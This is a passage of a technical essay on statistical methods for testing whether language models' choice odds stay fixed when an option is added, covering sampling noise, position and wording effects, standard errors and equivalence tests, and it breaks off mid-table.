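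Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Once two replies differ by a token, everything after that token can differ too, so rounding has many chances to change the final choice during a long reasoning trace. If the model outputs only a label, rounding has one chance to change it, and can do so only if the top two scores are very close.

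Label probabilities vary between runs even when the top label doesn't change. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts 50 times on several open-weight models, alongside different sets of other prompts. About 90% of the token probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, while about 1% varied by as much as 5 points. A 5-point range is 0.2 nats in log-odds when the probability is near 50%.

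The large variations occurred mostly for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, but the underlying scores varied by similar amounts at every probability. A model that gives option A a probability of 99% can therefore look stable in percentage points while its log-odds vary as much as another model's. Lowering the temperature doesn't make a shift easier to distinguish from this noise, because it magnifies the shift and the noise by the same factor.

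An experimenter who runs a model on their own hardware can remove the differences. Thinking Machines Lab wrote versions of the main calculations that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were then identical. In a speed test, an improved version of these calculations took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that software for serving models has begun to include such calculations. Customers of a hosted model generally can't control how it groups their requests, so they have to measure the noise by sending each prompt more than once.

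### Subtracting the noise

Noise makes shifts look larger on average because a shift's size can't be negative. If the true shift is zero and two measurements give +0.2 and −0.2 nats, the average shift is zero but the average size is 0.2 nats. Rajput and colleagues corrected for this in their study of Jev, where identical calls typically gave different results.

Suppose the measured log-odds in each menu equal the true log-odds plus an independent error that averages zero. Let the errors have variance v₂ in the two-option menu and v₃ in the three-option menu, and let Δ be the true shift. The measured shift D then satisfies

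E[D²] = Δ² + v₂ + v₃,

where E means the average over many repetitions. To estimate the noise, the experimenter sends each prompt a second time. Let n₂ be the difference between the two results for the two-option prompt, and n₃ the difference for the three-option prompt. Each difference contains two independent errors, so E[n₂²] = 2v₂ and E[n₃²] = 2v₃. Half the sum of the squared differences therefore has the same average as the noise in D², and subtracting it gives the squared excess,

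D² − (n₂² + n₃²)/2,

which averages exactly Δ².

If the measured shift is 0.30 nats and the repeat differences are 0.20 and 0.10, the squared excess is 0.090 − (0.040 + 0.010)/2 = 0.065, and its square root is 0.25 nats.

This formula applies when D comes from one call per menu. If the experimenter averages the two calls for each menu before computing D, the noise variance in D halves, so the correct amount to subtract is a quarter of the sum. In the example, subtracting half the sum would remove 0.025, but the noise contributes only 0.0125 on average.

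A single squared excess means little, and it can be negative. A measured shift of 0.10 nats with the same repeat differences gives −0.015, which has no real square root. The experimenter should keep the negative values, average over all the items and only then take the square root. Suppose four items have no true shift and give squared excesses of 0.03, −0.02, 0.01 and −0.02. Their average is zero, the correct value. Replacing the negative values with zero and taking the square roots before averaging would give 0.07 nats, all of it from noise.

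A simpler correction subtracts the average size of the repeat differences from the average size of the shifts. Rajput and colleagues tried both methods on artificial data with no true shifts. The squared excess averaged zero, but the simpler measure was too high. This can happen when one menu is noisier than the other. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1 nats for the two menus, the average size is about 0.25 nats for the measured shifts and 0.23 for the repeat differences.

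The smallest shift this method can detect depends on the number of items. The noise in Rajput and colleagues' shifts was typically 0.15 to 0.17 nats. With normally distributed noise of 0.16 nats and no true shift, the squared excess of one item has a standard deviation of about 0.036. Averaging over 50 items reduces the standard error to 0.005, so a typical shift of 0.10 nats, whose square is 0.01, is about the smallest they can detect.

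The same correction works for sampled answers. An experimenter with 200 answers per menu can split them into two sets of 100 and treat the sets as repeats. If the experimenter computes the shift from all 200 answers, the quarter rule applies.

The calls also have to be independent. Two copies of a prompt sent together may be processed in the same batch and get the same rounding, which makes the noise look too small. If the experimenter sends all the two-option prompts in the morning and all the three-option prompts in the afternoon, a change in the service during the day will look like an effect of the added option. Rajput and colleagues shuffled all their calls together and repeated the two-option menus at the end to check for drift. Repeating a prompt can't reveal a position effect, however, because the effect is the same every time and so remains in the corrected shift.

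## Controlling for option order, labels and wording

Adding an option also changes other parts of the prompt. If the new flight goes at the top of the list, the two original flights move down a place and get new letters. If it goes at the bottom, they keep their places and letters, but the second flight is no longer last, "A or B" in the instruction becomes "A, B or C", and an extra line separates both flights from the answer slot. Any of these changes could change the odds between the original two, whatever the new flight costs.

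A placebo option in the same position as a decoy changes the prompt in the same ways, so subtracting the placebo's shift in choices from the decoy's removes much of the effect of those changes. This doesn't work for testing whether adding the placebo itself violates Luce's axiom, because the placebo's shift is then the result and there is nothing to subtract from it. Such a test needs another way to remove position effects.

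### The mirrored correction

To keep each flight apart from its letter, call flight A the cheap flight and flight B the fast flight. Suppose that the flights' prices and durations alone give log-odds of g for cheap over fast, and that the first position, together with the letter "A", adds a premium of π. The experimenter sends the pair in both orders and reads the log-odds of the letter "A" against the letter "B" each time:

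cheap flight first: d₁ = g + π

fast flight first: d₂ = −g + π

Swapping the flights reverses the sign of the preference gap g but doesn't change the premium π, so (d₁ − d₂)/2 equals g and (d₁ + d₂)/2 equals π. For example, if g is 0.3 nats and π is 0.5, then d₁ is 0.8 and d₂ is 0.2, and half their difference is 0.3. "A" is the more likely answer in both orders, so an experimenter who used only one order would conclude that the model prefers whichever flight came first. Buchanan and Foster combined both orders of their investment menus in the same way.

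The correction assumes that the premium for being listed first is the same in both presentations. If the true gap is 0.3 nats and the premium is 0.7 when the cheap flight comes first but 0.3 when the fast one does, the readings are 1.0 and 0.0, and the correction returns 0.5. The experimenter can't detect this error from the two readings, because a true gap of 0.5 with a constant premium of 0.5 would produce the same pair. When the experimenter compares two menus, an equal error in both cancels. But an error of 0.2 that is present with two flights and absent with three would look like a shift of −0.2 nats.

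A position premium that varies with menu size is a problem only if the experimenter measures it at one menu size and reuses that value at another. Suppose the premium is 0.5 nats in pairs and 1.2 nats in menus of three. Reordering each menu separately removes both premiums, but subtracting the 0.5 nats measured in pairs from the premium in menus of three leaves 0.7 nats of position effect.

### Two identical options

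Listing the same option twice directly measures the premium an option gets from its position or label, because the two copies differ in nothing else. Buchanan and Foster did this with 170 investments, and nine of their twelve models gave one of the two copies more than 95% of the probability on average.

They also checked how often position decides a choice between different investments, by counting how often the seven open-weight models picked the same position in both orders and so switched investments when the order changed. The table gives this rate for pairs that trade return against risk and for pairs built to be about equally attractive.

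| Model | Identical investments: average share of the favoured copy | Trade-offs: same position picked in both orders | Near-equal pairs: same position picked in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 14% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60% | 18% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87% | 15% | 59% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 96% | 9% | 43% |
| Qwen3 8B | 99% | 20% | 53% |
| Qwen3 14B | over 99.9% | 16% | 39% |
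| Gemma 4 31B | over 99.9% | 4% | 36% |

When one investment was better on both return and risk, no model picked the same position twice in any of 1,260 comparisons. But Buchanan and Foster's counts do show position bias for near-equal pairs, which a menu experiment relies on. This contradicts their claim that the bias appears only when the options are identical, where it has no economic consequence.

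A strong preference between identical options doesn't predict how often position decides a model's real choices. Gemma 4 31B has the most extreme preference between copies, but position decides its trade-offs least often, because returns and risks also shift its log-odds a lot. Asking for reasoning first doesn't reliably help. In three of the four models that Buchanan and Foster tested this way, the average premium grew from 0.2–0.7 nats to 1.5–2.6 nats. In the fourth, it went from 0.3 to −1.1 nats.

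The premium also varies widely between menus. Qwen3 14B's score on the identical-option test implies an average gap of at least 7.6 nats between identical investments, but its premium averaged only 1.4 nats over the menus from which Buchanan and Foster estimated its attitude to risk. Qwen3 8B's premium averaged 0.3 nats on those menus and about −1.0 on pairs drawn at random from the same range of investments, so even its direction depended on which pairs were tested. A premium measured with identical options can therefore warn of a bias but is a poor way to correct for it on other menus, so each menu should also be run with its options in reverse order.

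### Three options and six orders

Three flights can appear in six orders. If each position only gave a flight a fixed advantage, it would be enough to test any one order and the same order with the cheap and fast flights swapped, because the advantages would cancel as they do in a pair. The other four orders matter when the choice also depends on which flights are next to each other or which of two rivals comes first.

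A common shortcut is to use the three rotations of one list:

- cheap, fast, added
- fast, added, cheap
- added, cheap, fast

Every flight appears once in every position, but the three rotations don't balance the flights' relative order. The cheap flight comes before the fast one in two of the three lists, and it is the only original flight that ever appears directly below the added one, where it might look better next to a bad offer. Suppose that listing a flight before its rival raises its log-odds by 0.3 nats. The three rotations then change the cheap flight's log-odds by 0.3, −0.3 and 0.3 nats, an average of 0.1. The same effect cancels in the mirrored pair of two-flight lists, so the experimenter would report a shift of 0.1 nats that has nothing to do with the added flight's price or duration. Using all six orders of the three flights would cancel the effect there too.

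Four options have 24 possible orders, but four of these orders provide most of the control over order effects that all 24 would. In the orders 1243, 2314, 3421 and 4132, each option takes each position once, directly follows each of the others once, and comes before each of the others half the time.

An average over orders can also hide instability. If the added flight moves the odds by 0.5 nats towards the cheap flight in three orders and by 0.5 nats away from it in the other three, the average shift is zero. When Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its odds fixed, they guarded against this by penalising changes in the odds in each of the six orders as well as in the average. An experimenter can report the spread across orders alongside the average, since a program that always sends the options in the same order gets the odds for that order.

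### Why to average log-odds

The cancellation works for log-odds but not for probabilities, because the premium is additive only in log-odds. Suppose the true gap between the flights is 0.3 nats in both menus, but the position premium is 2.0 nats in the pair and 0.5 nats once a third flight is added. For brevity, the example uses one order and its swap in each menu, and gives the cheap flight's share of the choices between the two flights.

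| Menu | Cheap flight first | Fast flight first | Average share | Log-odds of the average share | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 0.909 | 0.154 | 0.532 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| With the added flight | 0.690 | 0.450 | 0.570 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

Averaging the shares produces a false shift of 0.15 nats. A large premium pushes both shares towards the extremes, and their average ends up close to one half whatever the model prefers. This is the pooling problem described earlier, with orders in place of prompts. (Someone whose software shuffles the list before every call may still want the average share, because it is how often that software would pick the cheap flight.)

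If the model chooses the first option in all 50 sampled answers for one order, the log-odds for that order are infinite. A logistic regression on the counts from all orders, with one term for preference and one for position, avoids computing the log-odds for each order separately. Buchanan and Foster included such a position term when they estimated the commercial models' attitudes to risk. But if the model chooses the first option every time in both orders, the counts don't show which flight it prefers, and only label probabilities or a higher temperature can reveal the preference.

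### Letters, slots and sorted lists

Shuffling a list changes both an option's letter and its position. Teng and colleagues changed one at a time, in tests on five sets of questions with 2 to 20 options. In one version, the options kept their positions but took the letters a shuffle would have given them. In another, they moved but kept their letters. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed, before and after training the models on questions with shuffled options.

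| What moved | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 12B, trained | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters only | 9.1 | 5.4 | 14.0 | 3.8 |
| Places only | 12.0 | 8.4 | 22.7 | 6.8 |
| Both (an ordinary shuffle) | 11.9 | 5.6 | 20.0 | 6.0 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the dependence comes mainly from the options' positions rather than their letters. But when options move and keep their letters, the list may run C, A, B, and this unusual order could itself disturb a model. That would also explain why moving options with their letters changed more answers than a full shuffle. Letters clearly matter too, at least before training. Buchanan and Foster found no meaningful difference in their results when they replaced "A" and "B" with randomly chosen tokens, so the choice of letters may matter less than which letter each option gets.

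Training on shuffled lists reduced the effect of order but did not eliminate it. After one pass through 9,100 training questions, a shuffle still changed about 7% of answers. After three passes it changed about 6%, although accuracy had risen by about one percentage point. This training makes order a poor guide to the right answer, but it does not guarantee that a model will ignore order.

Sorting the options alphabetically makes every arrangement of the same set produce the same prompt, but the arbitrary choice of order still affects the answers. Sorting from Z to A instead of A to Z changed 7.2% of the trained Gemma model's answers and 8.5% of Qwen's, with no loss of accuracy in either direction. Sorting also doesn't keep positions and letters fixed between menus. A new option that sorts near the top moves every later option down a place and on to a new letter. Adding one irrelevant option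 to sorted lists still moved 2% to 3% of answers from one original option to another.

Most shifts in probability don't change the model's answer, so Teng and colleagues also measured probability drift. They used Feng's measure of change in the rescaled probabilities to compare results before and after adding an irrelevant option. With the trained letter prompt, the average drift was 3.8 percentage points for Gemma and 4.0 for Qwen. Averaging log-probabilities over all rotations of each list reduced it to 1.9 and 1.7 points. Roughly half the drift therefore seems to come from the options' positions, although rotations don't balance every effect of order.

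Some of the remaining drift must come from the added option's content. Set-LLM, an earlier design that Teng and colleagues rebuilt for comparison, gives all options the same position in the model's input, so shuffling them cannot change its answer. Its drift was still 3.4 and 3.8 points, because its answer comes from tokens that depend on every option.

### Scoring each option alone

Prism-1, Teng and colleagues' system that reads each option in its own block, removes both routes. The model first processes a shared text with the situation, the question, and a request to judge whether a candidate answer is correct. Every block starts at the same position number, directly after the shared text, and a mask on the attention mechanism lets its tokens draw on the shared text and on earlier tokens in the same block, never on another block. At the last token of the block, the system computes

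score = ln P(yes) − ln P(no),

and a softmax over the scores gives the probabilities of the options. No option has a letter or a place in a list, and adding one leaves every existing score as it was, apart from rounding.

Prism-1 was about as accurate as the letter prompt trained on the same data, getting 79.5% of questions right with Gemma and 78.0% with Qwen, against 80.4% and 77.9%. If the letter prompt is credited only for questions it answered correctly both before and after a shuffle, its accuracy drops to 77.8% and 74.3%, below Prism-1's. However, Prism-1 was about 4 points behind on a benchmark whose questions neither method had trained on. It also needs the extra training, without which it got only about 30% of the validation questions right.

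Scoring each option in isolation works badly for some questions. An answer such as "none of the above" or "the odd one out" has no meaning without the other options. Prism-1 also treats a duplicate as Luce's axiom requires, so a second copy of one option takes probability from all the others. Prism-1 cannot show menu effects, because an option's score doesn't change with the other options, but it can serve as a check on the rest of an experiment. If the same test finds a shift in Prism-1's scores, the test is faulty.

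### The worst of ten added options

Teng and colleagues also measured how often someone could change a decision by adding one option. For each question, they took ten irrelevant options from other questions and tried each one at the start, middle and end of the list. They counted the question as steered if any of these 30 variants moved the answer to a different original option. By this measure, an added option could steer 10.9% of decisions by Jev, the hosted model from the earlier tests on customers' messages, and 16.0% of decisions by Mercury Decide, a competing product from Inception.

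Both services sometimes answer an identical question differently. In a single repeat, the answer changed 1.3% of the time for Jev and 0.7% for Mercury Decide. These rates are too low a baseline for a test with 30 variants, where the answer has 30 chances to change through noise. Comparing Jev's 10.9% with 1.3% would therefore overstate the effect of the added options, making it look about eight times as large as noise. Teng and colleagues instead sent 31 identical copies of each question, treated one as the original and the others as variants, and scored them in the same way. Noise alone "steered" 5.1% of Jev's decisions and 1.5% of Mercury Decide's. The added options steered about twice as many decisions as noise did for Jev, and about eleven times as many for Mercury Decide.

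A statistic that takes the worst of many attempts needs a noise baseline that takes the worst of equally many. Calculating this baseline from the single-repeat rate doesn't work. If every question had a 1.3% chance of changing on each repeat, at least one of 30 repeats would change the answer for

1 − (1 − 0.013)³⁰ = 32%

of questions, and at 0.7% the figure would be 19%. The measured baselines are far lower, presumably because noise changes the answers to the same few nearly tied questions again and again. The number of such questions depends on the test set, so the baseline has to be measured on the same questions as the effect. Batching may also have lowered the measured noise, since all the copies went out in one request.

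Comparing identical copies doesn't control for position, because the options stay in the same places. With the trained letter prompt on the two open-weight models, one added option steered 6% to 9% of decisions when Teng and colleagues put it in whichever of three positions did the most harm. It steered only 2% to 3% when placed at the end of the list, where it changed no other option's letter. Choosing among three positions raises the first figure, but much of the steering probably came from moving the original options.

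### Wording

Options can be ordered in only a few ways, so an experimenter can often test them all, but there is no limit to the possible wordings. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2024) asked language models to choose between a five-hour flight for $200 and a two-hour flight for $350. The paper's current version tests newer models, including Gemma 4 12B, which chose the cheaper flight with probability 0.915. Adding five blank lines below the question lowered that probability to 0.593, a change of −2.0 nats in log-odds. This is about ten times the shift that an unrelated news topic typically caused in Jev.

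Mohammadi picked this case because it is striking, but blank lines affected other questions too. For three of the four models, at least one of four amounts of extra blank lines changed the log-odds on every one of 16 flight questions. Gemma 4 31B never gave the cheaper flight a probability above 0.001, but its log-odds varied by 5.2 nats depending on the number of blank lines.

A blank line changes the log-odds on one menu, but a more important problem for menu experiments is that the effect of a deliberate change can depend on the wording around it. Mohammadi added the word "only" before the lower price, as an advertiser might, and for Meta's Muse Glimmer the probability of the cheaper flight rose from 0.438 to 0.531. He then repeated the comparison with 1,024 versions of the question, made by combining ten small edits such as "Option" for "Flight". Adding "only" raised the probability in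 347 versions, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248, with an average effect of −0.01 nats. A study that used just the original wording would have reported a framing effect that reverses under many equally reasonable wordings.

The effect of an added option could also vary with wording. Under the three wordings of Buchanan and Foster's independence test, the implied shift for Gemma 4 31B was about 2.7, 1.8 and 1.9 nats. In the ranking of the seven open-weight models, only neighbours traded places, so comparisons between models may depend less on wording than the figure for any one model. Position effects were less stable. When choosing between identical investments, Ministral 3 8B gave the favoured copy 96% of the probability with one wording and 64% with another.

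It therefore makes sense to treat wording as a sampled factor. Before seeing any results, the experimenter writes a set of wordings that a reasonable person might have used. They then measure the shift under each wording and treat the results as a sample of the shifts that all such wordings would produce. Both menus should use the same wordings, apart from the added line and the changes it forces on the instruction. If blank lines add 2 nats to the log odds in both the pair and the menu of three, the shift between the menus is unaffected.

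### The error budget

Suppose that an experimenter uses W wordings and collects n answers per menu under each, spread evenly over the orders, from a model that is near even odds and almost never picks the added flight. With even odds, n answers give the log-odds of one menu a variance of about 4/n, and the shift between two menus a variance of 8/n. If the true shift also varies between wordings with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the average shift is

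√[(σ² + 8/n)/W].

More answers shrink only the second term. More wordings shrink both. The table uses a between-wording spread of 0.4 nats.

| Wordings | Answers per menu for each wording | Total answers | Standard error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.401 |
| 10 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.155 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.130 |
| 40 | 100 | 8,000 | 0.077 |

Collecting ten times as many answers with the same ten wordings lowers the standard error from 0.155 to 0.130, and more answers cannot bring it below 0.4/√10 = 0.126. Using four times as many wordings halves the original standard error. Using label probabilities removes the sampling term, but the standard error with ten wordings is still 0.126.

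If wordings cost nothing, the best plan would be to use a new one for almost every answer. In practice someone has to write each wording and check that it asks the same question. If that costs as much as k answers, the standard error for a given budget is smallest at

n = (2/σ)√k

answers per menu. With σ at 0.4 and a wording that costs as much as 400 answers, this gives 100.

The experimenter can compute a standard error without knowing σ in advance by dividing the standard deviation of the W measured shifts by √W. The result includes both sources of error. With ten wordings and 100 answers per menu, the measured shifts would have a standard deviation of about 0.49 nats, which is a variance of 0.24. Subtracting the sampling variance of 0.08, much as in the squared-excess correction, leaves a variance between wordings of 0.16, or a standard deviation of 0.4 nats.

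Experimenters often make the mistake of ignoring the wordings and treating all the answers as independent. With 1,000 answers per menu under each of ten wordings, there are 10,000 answers per menu, and the usual formula gives a standard error of √(8/10,000) = 0.028 nats, less than a quarter of the correct 0.130. The mistake is worse with a single wording. Even if the average shift over all wordings is zero, a wording one standard deviation from the average has a shift of 0.4 nats. With 10,000 answers per menu, that shift would be 14 standard errors from zero by the same formula, and the experimenter would report an overwhelming violation that another wording might reverse.

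Repeating one prompt gives independent draws from a single fixed distribution of answers. More draws give a more precise estimate of that distribution, but the prompt's wording affects all of them in the same way, so they are not independent evidence about how the model responds to an added option in general. This doesn't matter to an operator who will only ever send that one prompt, because the operator only needs to know that prompt's distribution.

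The unit of analysis, which is what n counts in the standard error, depends on the claim. It is the answer for a claim about one prompt, and the wording for a claim about how a model responds to a particular pair of flights. Variants of one template provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Mohammadi's 1,024 versions, for example, all come from the same ten edits.

To draw conclusions about choices between flights in general, an experimenter has to treat the flight pairs as a sample too. Using ten wordings on each of 50 pairs gives 500 combinations, but these are not 500 independent results. If a wording has the same effect on all 50 pairs, averaging over the pairs does not remove it, so with a spread of 0.4 nats across wordings the standard error again stays above 0.4/√10 = 0.126. Using a different wording for each pair lowers that part of the error to 0.4/√50 = 0.057,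 with a tenth as many prompts.

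## Testing whether the odds between two options stay fixed

A model is given a prompt listing flights A and B 1,000 times and picks each flight 500 times. When the prompt also lists flight C, the model picks A 480 times, B 330 times and C 190 times in another 1,000 answers. The odds of A against B have risen from 1 to 1.45. Luce's axiom requires them to stay at 1, so the experimenter has to work out how far they could have moved by chance.

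### The shift and its standard error

Let a₂ and b₂ be the numbers of times the model chose A and B from the menu of two, and a₃ and b₃ the numbers from the menu of three. The estimated log-odds shift is

D = ln(a₃/b₃) − ln(a₂/b₂),

and its standard error is

√(1/a₂ + 1/b₂ + 1/a₃ + 1/b₃).

In the example, D is ln(480/330) − ln(500/500) = 0.375 nats, and the standard error is √(1/500 + 1/500 + 1/480 + 1/330) = 0.095. The shift is 3.9 standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.56, so the choices violate Luce's axiom. This is true even though A's share of all answers fell from 50% to 48%, because B lost 170 choices when C was added and A lost only 20.

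The error formula follows from the variance of a binomial proportion. If the model makes n choices between A and B and picks A with probability p, A's share has variance p(1 − p)/n. A small change in the share changes the log-odds by 1/[p(1 − p)] times as much, so the log-odds have variance 1/[np(1 − p)]. This equals 1/(np) + 1/[n(1 − p)], the sum of the reciprocals of the two expected counts. Answers to the two menus are independent, so the variance of the difference in log-odds is the sum of the two menus' variances. C's count is not in the formula because C affects the error only by leaving fewer choices for A and B. The smallest count contributes most to the error. If B had received 10 choices from the larger menu, the standard error would exceed 0.31 however large the other counts were.

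At even odds, and when the model never picks the added option, this reduces to the earlier √(8/n) for n answers per menu. Detecting a shift of s nats with 80% probability at the usual 5% level then takes about 63/s² answers per menu, or about 1,600 for a shift of 0.2 nats and 6,300 for 0.1. Seshadri and Ugander (2020) report in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* that a rough calculation for this same comparison in Luce's 1959 book also seemed to call for thousands of observations.

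### Empty cells and rounded probabilities

Suppose the model picks A over B by 196 to 4 in the pair, and then picks A 199 times, C once and B never from the menu of three. The estimated shift is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts of A and B, which gives a shift of 2.2 nats with a standard error of 1.5. But the estimate depends heavily on the constant, since adding 0.1 instead gives 3.7 nats. Fisher's exact test needs no constant. If the odds were equal, all four choices of B would fall in the same menu by chance about 12% of the time, so the counts are weak evidence of any shift.

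Empty cells are unavoidable when an experimenter has many prompts and few answers to each. In the judging test described in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, each judge saw each menu three times per prompt, too few for separate log-odds. The analysis therefore used the Mantel–Haenszel estimator of the odds ratio,

Σ(a₃b₂/N) / Σ(b₃a₂/N),

where the sums run over prompts and N is the number of choices of A or B on a prompt, counting both menus. A prompt with an empty cell still contributes to the sums. The logarithm of the result estimates a shift within prompts, so it is immune to the pooling artefact. For the two wordings whose pooled odds appeared to shift by 0.68 nats, it gives exactly zero. The intervals in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* come from drawing prompts at random with replacement, recomputing the estimate each time and taking the middle 95% of the results. This method allows for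 the fact that judgments of one prompt resemble each other, which the four-count formula does not.

Rounded probabilities such as Jev's cause the same problem, and a third of those in a pilot run were exactly zero. Rajput and colleagues added 0.005, half a rounding step, to each probability before taking the ratio, so probabilities of 1.00 and 0.00 give log-odds of 5.3 nats instead of infinity. Adding a constant can itself shift the log-odds slightly. If A and B fall from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.45 and 0.05, their ratio stays at 9, but the smoothed log-odds fall by 0.04 nats. The analysis is therefore worth repeating with another constant. None of the study's verdicts changed when the constant was 0.01.

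### Shifts that cancel

In a test of many flight pairs, whether the odds stay fixed depends on the typical size of the shifts, which an experimenter can measure with the root mean square (the square root of the average squared shift). The signed mean can miss shifts because opposite ones cancel, as they do across option orders. If a placebo moves the odds 0.3 nats towards A on half the pairs and 0.3 nats towards B on the rest, the signed mean is zero, but the root mean square is 0.3 nats. The signed mean is useful for testing whether a kind of added option systematically favours one side, as a decoy should favour its target.

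In tests by Rajput and colleagues, the odds given by Qwen3.5-4B-Base typically shifted by 0.70 to 1.10 nats. Yet adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer shifted them by an average of only −0.01 nats, which looks like near-perfect agreement with Luce's axiom.

Noise inflates the typical size, but repeated calls allow the squared-excess correction described earlier. With counts from separate menus, one can instead divide each D by its standard error and add up the squares of the results. If Luce's axiom holds for every pair in a set of 50, this sum averages 50 and exceeds 67.5 only 5% of the time. If every standard error is 0.1 nats and every true shift is 0.1 nats in either direction, the sum averages 100. The test would nearly always detect those shifts, even if they cancelled out and the signed mean was zero.

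Testing the 50 pairs separately at the 5% level gives a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of at least one false alarm, even if the odds never move. Holm's method keeps that chance at 5%. With m tests, the experimenter sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. For p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.20, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The two smallest count as violations, and 0.030 does not, though it would have counted in a single test at the 5% level.

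### Choice shares pooled across menus

Psychologists often measure context effects with two three-option menus, {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}, where C should favour A and D should favour B. Among choices of A or B, they calculate the share that went to the favoured option (the target) rather than the other (the competitor). Without a context effect, this share should average 50%. Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022) show in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* that a common way of calculating this share is biased.

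In their example, a participant picks the target 30 times and the competitor 20 times from a menu where A is the target, then picks the target 10 times and the competitor 15 times from a menu where B is the target. The target's shares are 60% and 40%, which average 50%. The odds of A against B are 30 to 20 in the first menu and 15 to 10 in the second, so the log-odds shift is zero. But adding up the counts first gives 40 target choices out of 75, or 53%, which looks like a small context effect. The pooled figure is above 50% because the first menu has more choices of A and B, so it gets more weight, and its target is the more popular option.

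The remedy is to calculate the share within each menu and then average the shares with equal weight. The log-odds shift also avoids the problem, because it compares odds calculated separately for each menu. Katsimpokis and colleagues reanalysed five experiments on people, each testing the attraction, compromise and similarity effects. In 4 of the 15 cases, whether an effect was present depended on the calculation used. Three effects appeared only in the pooled share and one only in the equally weighted share. None of the four was an attraction effect, because people seldom choose a decoy, so the total number of choices of A or B is similar in the two menus. In an experiment with a language model, refusals could unbalance the menus in the same way, even if the model never picks the added option.

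### Showing that the odds did not move

A shift that isn't significantly different from zero may still be large. Suppose a model picks A and B 100 times each from the pair, then picks A 95 times, B 90 times and C 15 times once C is added. D is 0.05 nats with a standard error of 0.20, which is not significant. But the 95% interval runs from −0.35 to 0.45 nats, so adding C may have multiplied the odds by almost 1.6. With too few answers, nearly any model could appear to satisfy Luce's axiom.

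An equivalence test requires evidence that any shift in the odds is too small to matter. Before collecting data, the experimenter chooses a margin, the largest shift that would not matter. One test must rule out a shift above the margin and another must rule out a shift below minus the margin, each at the 5% level. Both tests pass if the 90% interval for D lies entirely inside the margin. In the example that interval is −0.28 to 0.39, so the data don't establish equivalence with a margin of 0.10 nats. If the true shift were zero and the odds even, an 80% chance of passing with that margin would require about 6,900 answers per menu.

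The margin should depend on how the probabilities will be used. If a program acts when A's share of the choices between A and B exceeds 55%, and the share is normally 60%, a shift of about 0.20 nats is enough to stop it, so a margin of 0.20 would be too wide. With plenty of data, a shift can be both statistically significant and within the equivalence margin. For example, a shift of 0.03 nats with a standard error of 0.01 violates Luce's axiom but counts as equivalent under any margin of 0.05 or more.

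An average change near zero is not enough, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel. Rajput and colleagues therefore used two criteria when they tested whether separate questions in one call to Jev affect each other. The 90% interval for the average change in A's probability had to lie within two percentage points of zero, and the typical change for one message had to be below one point. All nine conditions passed, including one with 128 unrelated yes-or-no questions in the same call. The average change was never above 0.06 points, and the typical change was below 0.3 points.

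Katsimpokis and colleagues prefer Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if the odds shift than if they stay fixed. Researchers usually take a value below 1/3 as moderate evidence for fixed odds. The result depends on which shifts the experimenter considered plausible beforehand, much as the result of an equivalence test depends on its margin.

### How far one comparison reaches

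A study that adds one option to one pair, comparing {A, B} with {A, B, C}, tests only one restriction of Luce's axiom, that D equals zero. The number of independent restrictions the axiom imposes on the choice probabilities grows quickly with the number of options, reaching 4,088 across every possible menu from a set of ten.

Seshadri and Ugander proved a lower bound on the number of sampled choices needed to test them all. Even for the best possible test, the number needed to detect the hardest violation of a given size grows at least as fast as √d, apart from a logarithmic correction. Here d is the total number of options across all the menus tested, counting an option each time it appears. For all menus from n options, d is n × 2ⁿ⁻¹. Going from 10 options to 20 multiplies √d by 45, and the proven minimum by roughly 23 after the logarithmic correction. The proof leaves a constant unspecified,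 so it gives the minimum's rate of growth but not the actual number of choices.

A test with a low worst-case error needs many samples because a violation may be confined to a few of a huge number of menus, and the test has to detect it wherever it occurs. Reading label probabilities removes the need to sample, but 20 options still form over a million menus. Seshadri and Ugander conclude that researchers should restrict the test to menus that matter to them. If they use only pairs, the minimum number of samples grows no faster than the number of options. However, a test on pairs can only check whether the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C equal the odds of A against C, and can't show what happens when an option is added.

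Standard tests from economics don't avoid this problem. The best known, by Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden, fits Luce's model to the choices with and without one option and compares the estimates. Seshadri and Ugander point out that the test checks only the effect of removing that option. They also cite simulations in which tests of this type often rejected Luce's axiom on data that obeyed it, even with very large samples, and often missed real violations.

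### The Jev study

Rajput and colleagues applied many of these methods in October 2026, in a preregistered study of 299,463 calls to Jev. They fixed their hypotheses, decision rules, messages, added options and analysis code before the first measurement. They used 1,000 messages to a bank (77 possible labels), 1,000 everyday requests (150 labels) and, as a control, 500 news articles (four labels). Option A was the correct label, and B was the wrong label that Jev had rated highest in a separate run.

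Each text took 46 calls in the main experiment. Six offered only the pair, three in each order. Each of the five added options took eight calls, one for each of the six possible orders, plus one repeat of each of the two orders that put the added option last. The table gives the results for contested texts, where Jev had given A and B at least 5% each. The typical shift is the root mean square after subtracting noise, and the signed shift is positive when the odds moved towards the correct label.

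| Added option | Typical shift: bank, requests, news (nats) | Signed shift, added option last (95% interval) | Signed shift, added option first | Its probability (bank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
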